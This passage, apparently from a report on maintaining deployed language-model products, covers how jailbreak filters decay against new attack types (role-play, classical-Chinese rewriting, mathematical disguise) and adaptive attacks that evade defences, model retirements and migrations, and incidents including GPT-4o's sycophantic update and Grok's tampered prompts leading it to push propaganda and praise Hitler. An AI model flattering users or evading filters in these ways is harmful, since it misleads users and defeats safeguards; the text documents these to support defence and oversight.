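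*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its filter classified every prompt correctly in a random test, but only 75.5% when most of the attacks were of types missing from its training data. In the random test, 70.1% of the prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. If an operator buys a filter advertised as 99% accurate and later measures 80%, it may be seeing the filter's real performance for the first time. Training on older samples and testing on newer ones avoids part of this problem. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that many published results on attack detection are unsound, partly because the training data included samples from after the test period.

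### Updating a filter in live use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat required an update. The paper examines six of them. Some were familiar harmful requests in a new disguise, and others were on subjects that the filter had never learned. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

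| New threat | Filter released on March 30 | Just before the update for this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58 | 69 | 97 |

The middle columns differ little, so updating against one threat gave only slight protection against the next. An outdated filter can also frustrate honest users as well as let attacks through. Before the updates, the filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 67% of harmless requests that used role-play. Afterwards, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless role-play.

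The low scores overstate how weak the filter was on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor chose these threats after they had got past it. Sangfor also has a product to sell. However, the updated filter scored 92–97 on attacks that the researchers reproduced from other groups' published methods. Some threats are specific to their setting. Filters from Google and Meta scored below 1 on territorial sovereignty, a subject their makers may never have intended them to cover. When a regulator or customer forbids a new subject, the correct answers change as well as the inputs.

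The main benefit of automating the updates was speed. Sangfor's staff had needed 40–90 hours to update the filter for one threat. An automated system that writes new examples, checks them and retrains the filter took 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It handled 14 of the 15 threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system had failed twice.

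An update can begin with very few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), two methods cut the success rate of attacks more than fifteenfold when given one example of each type, although refusals of harmless requests generally rose. The benefit may not last. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of web addresses generated by malicious software, an older problem in computer security, and found that models trained on data from 2023 became markedly worse within one or two years. These studies include no comparable multi-year record for language-model filters.

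### Why attackers are harder to keep up with

Ordinary users do not choose their questions to expose a product's weaknesses. Their questions next month will mostly resemble this month's, so a recent sample is a fair guide to what they will ask. In the notation introduced earlier, the distribution of questions P_t(x) changes largely independently of the product f. Attackers instead try prompts against f until one works, then reuse or share it. Repairing the weakness changes f and gives them a reason to look for another.

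The good results from weekly retraining depend on Piet and colleagues' assumption that attackers either did not know about the filter or did not adapt to it. When they tested the retrained filter on two families of machine-generated attacks that were absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It tests whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, so it does not depend on the wording of past attacks. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve recent defences and got past them.

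Defenders can search for weaknesses too. OpenAI says it updated the agent in its Atlas browser, with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, after finding a new class of prompt injection through its own automated attack tests. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expects to keep repeating this process because prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

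## What happens when the provider changes or retires the model?

An operator's code refers to a rented model by name. If the name is general, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, the provider can switch it to a newer model without announcing the change, so the product may run on a model the operator never tested. A dated name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, keeps the product on one version until the provider retires it. The provider then normally refuses requests for that version, and the product fails unless somebody has moved it to another model.

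Providers design some general model names to point to newer versions over time. Google moves gemini-flash-latest to each new release of that type, including previews, and gives two weeks' notice by email. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation, Google clarified in July 2026 that this notice applies to breaking changes, meaning those that make existing code fail. A new version that merely answers differently may therefore arrive without an email.

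Google has also begun to reroute requests for old models instead of refusing them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 it announced that requests for that model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator that had chosen 3.7 Flash by its exact name was therefore using a different model within eight weeks of the release. Rerouting can prevent an outage, but it changes the product without anyone having tested it, and some requests may still fail. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which no longer supports some older settings and is stricter about tool calls, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements.

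### How much notice providers give

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent case | Notice in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, shutting down on January 14, 2027 | Three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5, retiring on January 22, 2027 | 60 days |
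| Google | Two weeks for previews; an earliest possible date for some other models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rerouted on December 1, 2026 | 29 days |

These promises have not been very firm. OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half the usual notice. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it cites no such reason here. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes Google's policy for previews as at least two weeks' notice, yet Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing it. On September 18, 2026, Google told customers that it was not withdrawing its 2.5 models, but six weeks later it announced it was rerouting two of them.

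Anthropic has openly shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In autumn 2024, its *Model Deprecations* page set a minimum of six months, with an exception for its little-used first models. The current page, *Model deprecations*, sets a minimum of 60 days, and every notice since August 2025 has given between 60 and 114 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, generally a year after release, so an operator can plan before any notice arrives.

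The same model can have different retirement dates depending on who sells it. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own schedule for Claude models, and Anthropic advises customers on cloud platforms not to rely on its emails for notice. Microsoft limits generally available models on Azure to existing customers 12 months after launch and schedules their retirement at 18 months. Google blocks new access on its cloud service one month before a model retires. Chat apps follow a separate timetable. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave the app, while developers could continue using it.

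### Did the model get worse, or only different?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of how a model can change while keeping the same name, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

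Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that these tests did not measure ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that switched from habitually answering "prime" to habitually answering "not prime" would seem to get much worse. In the coding test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The test did not check whether the code was otherwise correct.

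The objection is right about the coding test but only partly right about the primes. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added non-prime numbers to the test, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to chance. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when instructed to. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) also single out weaker instruction-following in their summary of the study in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. For an operator, a change in behavior can be as damaging as a loss of ability. For example, a product that passes the model's code straight to another program will break if the model adds formatting marks, even if the code itself is good.

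Guan and colleagues also report a study of GPT-4 on a training exam for radiologists. When the researchers repeated the questions several months later, the model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That is a large change for a medical tool, but it does not show that the model got worse, because answers can change from wrong to right. Some of the changes may also be unrelated to an update, because a model can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

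A better test uses several prompts and data with known correct answers. Ma and colleagues asked five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 to label 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. They wrote four prompts for each dataset and treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the prompt and update combinations, in most cases by more than 5 percentage points.

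In one of the updates, OpenAI replaced one version of gpt-3.5-turbo with another under the same name, without announcing the change. On the online comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Another update was forced, because OpenAI had scheduled text-davinci-003 for retirement. On the replacement model, the prompt that had worked best fell from 93.8% to 73.3%, below the prompt with examples, which scored 82.0%.

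Even updates that improved overall accuracy nearly always made at least one correct label wrong. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Among the programmers' discussions, 90% of the newly wrong labels were on toxic discussions, although fewer than half of the discussions were toxic.

However, accuracy is a poor measure for the online comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model in the study. Most of the lost accuracy on this task must have come from models labelling non-toxic comments as toxic. The models are also old, and Ma and colleagues did not rewrite the prompts to suit each one. Their result shows the risk of changing a model without changing the prompt, as happens when the provider changes the model without telling anyone.

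### How late do developers migrate?

Kim examined what developers do when a provider retires a model, using commits from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved change with a short description. Kim searched for descriptions that mention a retired model and a move away from it, and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned a model that had already been shut down.

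Two people checked 300 of the matching commits by hand and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The rest made other changes, such as updating a list of available models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim weighted the commits to correct for this, which raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the migrations made after shutdown, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months.

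Some applications migrated late without having broken. Among the genuine late migrations in the hand-checked sample, 40% repaired a live failure, 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Since 82% of genuine migrations were late, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the model had gone. The estimate is rough because the sample did not mirror the real mix of providers and a developer may fix a failure without describing it.

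The study also leaves out applications that nobody ever migrated, because they produce no commit. Including them would presumably raise the share counted as late. However, the study may also overstate lateness, because its search depends on developers naming the old model, and those who upgrade in advance may mention only the new one. Commercial teams may also watch deadlines more closely than the owners of public projects do, although popularity made no difference within the sample. About 82% of migrations were late both in projects that no user had marked as a favourite and in those that at least 100 users had.

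Experience did not seem to help much. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73% of the time, both at the first retirement and at later ones, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate improvement. Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, so a provider loses few of these customers by retiring a model at short notice.

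### Does longer notice help?

Developers were late in 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, 66% from OpenAI's and 64% from Google's. They were late in 13% of migrations from the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building chatbots that shut down on August 26, 2026, after a year's notice.

Kim fitted a formula to the commits concerning OpenAI and Anthropic. If p is the chance that a migration is late, then

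log(p / (1 − p)) = a − 1.36 × log(days of notice)

where a is a constant. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of being late. Tripling the notice multiplies these odds by 3^(−1.36), or 0.22. Suppose that 89% of migrations are late at 60 days' notice, which is odds of 8.1 to 1. At 180 days the odds would be 1.8 to 1, and 64% would be late.

Six months' notice may therefore still leave most migrations late. The formula also probably makes the effect of notice look more certain than it is. Anthropic gave the shortest notice in the data and OpenAI the longest, so other differences between their customers could explain part of the result. When Kim compared the 13 retirements with each other, the correlation was moderate and fell just short of statistical significance (−0.53, p = 0.06). Some retirements clearly didn't fit the pattern, such as that of GPT-4's vision preview, where OpenAI gave 183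 days' notice and 97% of migrations were still late.

The 13% figure for the Assistants API may be low for two reasons. Leaving the API means rewriting code, not just changing a model name, which may prompt developers to plan. Kim also collected the data only about a month after the API closed, and most late migrations take longer than that to appear. If they appear at the pace seen in the whole sample, the final share would be about 36%, still far below the 89% for Anthropic's models.

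When notice was short, developers also made more of their fixes right after the shutdown. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, they made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. Fixes about doubled for the Assistants API and hardly increased for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown date Google had postponed.

### What breaks, and how much work it takes to fix

Usually the failure is obvious, because requests return an error and the feature stops working. But in 8% of genuine migrations in the hand-checked sample, the application's code hid the error by showing the user an apology, an empty result or sample data. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. Developers write such code so that a brief fault doesn't crash the product, but it can also hide a permanent fault for weeks.

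In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name directly into it. They could have kept the name in a settings file and changed it there. A quarter of migrations required changes in three or more files. The amount of work depended on how the application used the model:

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
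|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the extra training does not carry over to the next model. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 62 such cases. In the hand-checked sample, the three more complex types each needed between 224 and 411 new lines. On OpenAI's service, fine-tuned models shut down with their base model, and OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs there after January 6, 2027. An operator whose fine-tuned GPT-4.1 stops working on January 14 will have to submit any replacement fine-tuning job by January 6 or find another way to build the product.

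Most of the work in a careful migration is testing, which a count of changed lines doesn't measure. Few of these developers seem to have tested much. Only 8% of the commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests. Most developers just replaced one model name with another. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell more often than not after such a swap.

### A migration step by step

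*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful approach at Tursio, whose product turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired after a year's notice. The company moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would retire that model too, so Tursio had to move again, to GPT-4.1.

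The product's existing prompts passed every test on the original model, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Even small failure rates matter because the product calls a model 33 times for an average question. If each call failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one call would fail in 28% of questions.

Tursio's procedure starts by running a set of test questions on the new model with the old prompts. The company chose 110 questions based on real use and graded them by difficulty. The hardest leave something for the model to infer. GPT-4.1, for example, failed to sort results by date when somebody asked how a figure had changed over time. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that the rest of the software could not read.

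Developers then repair the prompts that failed, using the provider's guide to the new model. OpenAI warned in its guide that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. Tursio therefore expanded a short instruction for extracting search filters into a list of rules that set the output format, required the model to infer columns the user had not named, and specified what to return when there was nothing to filter. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

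After the repairs, developers rerun the test questions and correct the prompts until every question passes. They then run a separate set of tests that covers the product's current workload. If any of those tests fails, they add questions to the first set and start again.

With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all of Tursio's tests. Developers kept editing the prompts until the tests passed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions outside the test set. Tripathi and colleagues work for Tursio and report only its experience. Their first migration took a couple of months, about as long as Anthropic's whole notice period. They say the procedure has cut this to a couple of weeks.

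Suppose the invented housing-benefit assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and the city has chosen Claude Opus 5.5 to replace it. Staff replace the old model's name everywhere it appears in a test copy of the code. The first request fails because the code also sets a temperature, a number that controls how much the replies vary, and newer Claude models accept only the default. Staff remove the setting and run their test questions. The rent-cap answers are correct but no longer link to the city's guidance. The request for links was only implicit in the old prompt, so staff add an explicit instruction and rerun all the questions, including those that passed before. They then try a sample of last month's real questions and compare the cost and speed of the two models, as OpenAI also advises, before switching the live product.

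### Pinning a version or following the latest

Pinning a model version lets an operator complete these steps before users get the new model. Using a name that always points to the latest version avoids retirement deadlines and brings improvements sooner, but each new version reaches users before the operator has tested it. Pinning is the better choice for a product that has a test set and someone to run it.

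Kim's data contain little evidence that pinning causes outages. The people who checked the migrations by hand agreed that a pinned version was the cause in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. Leaving the date off a model's name does not necessarily avoid retirement either, since Anthropic is retiring claude-opus-4-5 on the same day as the dated version.

The choice between pinning a model version and following the latest one is harder for a product that nobody maintains. If the model is pinned, the product will eventually stop working, which is at least likely to attract attention. A product that follows the latest version may go on answering for years with prompts written for a much older model. If it answers questions about benefit rules, no answer may be safer than a wrong one, but it probably makes sense to keep a tool running if it only suggests recipe titles.

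Pinning a model version also protects an operator only as far as the provider allows. Google can reroute requests for an exactly named model to a different one, and changes to the serving software can alter a pinned model's replies. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that extends access to a retired model. To keep a model indefinitely, though, an operator has to run an openly available one on machines it controls, and must then deal with the model's ageing knowledge alone.

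Operators also face a trade-off in when to migrate. When OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, its *Deprecations* page recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but it now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator that moved promptly had more time to repair its prompts but may have to migrate again sooner than one that waited.

Some developers route their requests through software that makes it easy to swap models. Kim concludes that this makes the change smaller, but the median migration added 20 lines in projects with the software and 8 in projects without it, perhaps because the applications that used it were more complex to begin with. Migrations were late about as often in both groups, at 70% with the software and 72% without it. Somebody still has to notice the deadline, and OpenAI now lists shutdown dates in machine-readable form. Kim suggests an automatic check that blocks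 new releases of an application while it names a model close to retirement. This check only runs when a developer changes the code, so a product that nobody edits also needs a scheduled check that alerts a named member of staff.

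## How do updates and repairs themselves make a product worse?

When an operator retrains a filter, edits a prompt or moves to a newer model, some answers that the product used to get right can become wrong. A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it, and a positive flip is the reverse.

Average accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned the open models Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy went from 72.74% to 72.91%, which looks like no change at all. But 10.27% of the answers had gone from right to wrong, and the other shares follow by subtraction:

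| | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 right | 62.47% | 10.27% | 72.74% |
| Llama 1 wrong | 10.44% | 16.82% | 27.26% |
| Total | 72.91% | 27.09% | 100% |

Someone who switched from Llama 1 to Llama 2 would have lost one in seven of the correct answers Llama 1 gave. Such losses can occur even when overall accuracy improves by more. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, yet Llama 2 failed about a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

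Whether such an update is worth making depends on how much a lost answer costs. Let p be the share of positive flips, n the share of negative flips, and w the cost of losing a correct answer relative to the benefit of gaining one. The update is worthwhile only if

p > w × n

In the table, p is barely larger than n, so the update does harm if a lost answer hurts users even 2% more than a new one helps them. When the researchers moved from Phi 1.5 to the much better Phi 2, n was 3.09% and p was 11.35%, so w could be as high as 3.6 without the update doing harm. In many products w is plausibly well above 1, because people stop checking answers that have always been right. Echterhoff and colleagues even count a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

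### Can providers avoid negative flips?

Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent flips with further training. Wherever the new model predicted the wrong next piece of text, they trained it towards the old model's predictions. Elsewhere, they trained it towards the new model's original predictions. On the test in the table, this cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so some of the reduction may reflect a better model. The method did little when the new model was already much better than the old one, and flips increased slightly in one such case. It also requires the weights of both models, which an operator renting a closed model doesn't have.

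Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of such errors in five updates to small open models (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old one had solved.

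No warning sign worked best everywhere. On a large multiple-choice test, low confidence in the new model's answer identified flips well, scoring 0.82–0.85 where 0.5 is guessing, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that information, which is seldom available in a live product, the score fell to 0.59–0.63. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also gets questions wrong that the new one gets right.

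An update can make a product worse for its users without causing wrong answers. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

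OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the behaviour more generally to a focus on short-term feedback.

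OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The user trial was a weak check for flattery because, like the training, it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preference for agreement, which had distorted the training, could also make the update look like an improvement.

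By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

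### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software that served them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each fault.

From August 5, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unexpectedly sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. The software tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got one poor reply after another while others noticed nothing. During this period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

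On August 25, a faulty setting on another group of servers began to give high probability to pieces of text that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault was the hardest to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. At each step, the server calculates the probability of every possible next piece of text and chooses among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these candidates, but under certain conditions it could leave out the most likely one. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for what looked like a narrower bug. They believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround in August 2025, which exposed the deeper fault.

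Anthropic already released changes to a small group first, called a canary release, and ran regular tests. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

Engineers undid the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, although the routing fix took until September 18 to reach every platform. For the remaining fault, they restored the earlier code and then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic listed that fault as resolved on September 9 in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), but added three days later that the fault had also affected another model, Opus 3.

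Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized this plan. Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one piece of code, and objected that Anthropic was relying even more on broad evaluations. His objection is partly justified for the approximate method, because engineers could compare its results directly with those of an exact one. But the bug appeared only under some conditions, so a simple unit test might have missed it too.

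### Grok's system prompt

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 they noticed an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

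On May 14, someone changed the prompt again to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept raising the supposed genocide of white people in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review, as the company acknowledged in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), so no test before release could have caught it. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

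Less than two months later, Grok began praising Hitler after xAI updated code outside the approved prompt. The update, made on the night of July 7, added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Testing the approved prompt by itself would probably not have revealed the fault, because the extra instructions were not in it. Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X.

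To find the cause of Grok's behaviour, xAI ran experiments that removed parts of the chatbot's instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three lines that xAI held responsible. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, which led it to echo extremist posts. xAI deleted the old code and reorganised the system.

The failure also left traces online that a new prompt couldn't remove. A week later, xAI had to edit the instructions for its model Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, the model had searched the web and found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

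Outsiders can check only part of xAI's explanations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Grok's criticism of Musk and Trump stayed muted after xAI had removed the February instruction. It suggests that xAI may also steer answers by other means, such as further training. This is unproven, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a published prompt as a full record of what has changed.

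### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes another run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code rather than to the model's weights.

| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
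| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster restarts | A forgetful, repetitive assistant |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | Worse code |

Reasoning effort sets how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default to medium after its tests showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits at that setting, so the company misjudged what users wanted more than it missed a fault. It announced the change in the product and explained how to reverse it, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting after more complaints.

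Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of that session, so Claude kept editing code with less and less record of its reasons. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

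The error went unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many staff used an internal version of Claude Code, where an unrelated experiment with message queues made the problem harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the error in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

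The length limit capped Claude at 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss in quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with the limit in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss without a large test set. Anthropic had added the limit because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also applied to older models. Anthropic now says it will restrict such instructions to the model they are meant for.

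### Why overlapping faults look like chance

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Someone who always started fresh sessions would never have had reasoning deleted, but someone who often resumed old ones would still have had trouble after Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7. None of the three changes was active from April 11 to April 15, so the product could seem to recover and then get worse again. Together, such reports resemble the usual mix of good and bad experiences with a model whose answers vary anyway.

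A fault that affects little traffic also hardly changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of answers affected by a fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, complaints rise from 2% to 2.14%. At 16% of traffic, they reach 4.88%. This may be why Anthropic could mistake the early reports in August 2025 for normal variation and saw a spike only after the routing change made the fault worse.

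The most obvious faults were found fastest. Grok's outbursts lasted hours and GPT-4o's flattery lasted days, but the misrouting of Claude requests lasted a month. Operators therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a scandal as evidence that their last update was harmless.

### Safeguards before and after a change

Faults are easier to trace when developers make one change at a time. But changes that cause no trouble separately can cause it in combination, as OpenAI's did, so the complete version that users will receive also needs to be tested.

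Ablation can help engineers find a harmful instruction in a prompt. They test the full prompt, then test it again with each line removed in turn, and compare the scores. A prompt of 20 lines needs 20 extra runs. If two lines each cause the same fault, removing either one alone won't fix it, and testing every pair would take another 190 runs. Because each run costs money, it makes sense to start with the most recently added lines.

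In a gradual rollout, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and widens it only if quality holds. A soak period is a set time that the new version must run, in testing or with a small group, before wider release, so that slow faults have time to appear. For example, a five-minute trial could never have exposed an error that began after an idle hour. Anthropic promised both measures for any change to Claude Code that might lower the quality of its answers. But it had already used small canary groups in 2025, and OpenAI had tried its update on a few users. A gradual rollout catches only problems that someone measures, and it can also miss a fault that depends on a later change elsewhere, as when the new routing in August 2025 enlarged an existing problem.

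Staff who test a product should use the version that customers have. Anthropic has said that more of its employees will do so.

Rolling back to the previous version limits the damage even when nobody yet understands the cause, if the provider has not retired the previous model. Rollback is simplest for a new feature that few people depend on. Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that technology companies had withdrawn AI features within days of release that summer. Rolling back an older change is harder because it removes improvements people have come to rely on.

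Suppose the city in the invented housing-benefit example wants its assistant to give shorter answers. Staff add a length limit to the prompt and change nothing else. They rerun their test questions and check both the average score and which answers became wrong, looking especially for any that now leave out an exception to the rent cap. If the results are good, they use the new prompt for 5% of users for two weeks, including the first of the month, when many tenants pay rent. They keep the old prompt ready and decide in advance what would make them restore it.

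### Is more maintenance always better?

These cases show that updating a product more often does not necessarily improve it. Most of the harmful changes were attempts to make the product faster, cheaper or more helpful. Even removing an obsolete workaround exposed a fault that the workaround had masked.

But these cases don't justify leaving a product alone. The Grok failure in July came from old instructions that nobody had removed from the code. Each episode ended because people monitored the product, listened to complaints and changed it again. A product that nobody updates also keeps making more errors as its facts go out of date and new kinds of attack appear.

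The episodes also don't show how often updates do harm. They became known because the failures were large enough for companies to explain publicly, and there is no matching count of updates that went well. Ma and colleagues' tests of older models come closer to giving a rate.

Monitoring and testing are unlikely to make a product worse, because they don't change its answers. An operator should change the product only as often as it can check the results. If a city can properly test one prompt revision a month, weekly revisions will probably make its assistant less reliable. But waiting for the next monthly revision to correct an outdated benefit rule would mislead more tenants, because the current answer is already wrong.

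## How can a change in a model's quality be detected reliably?

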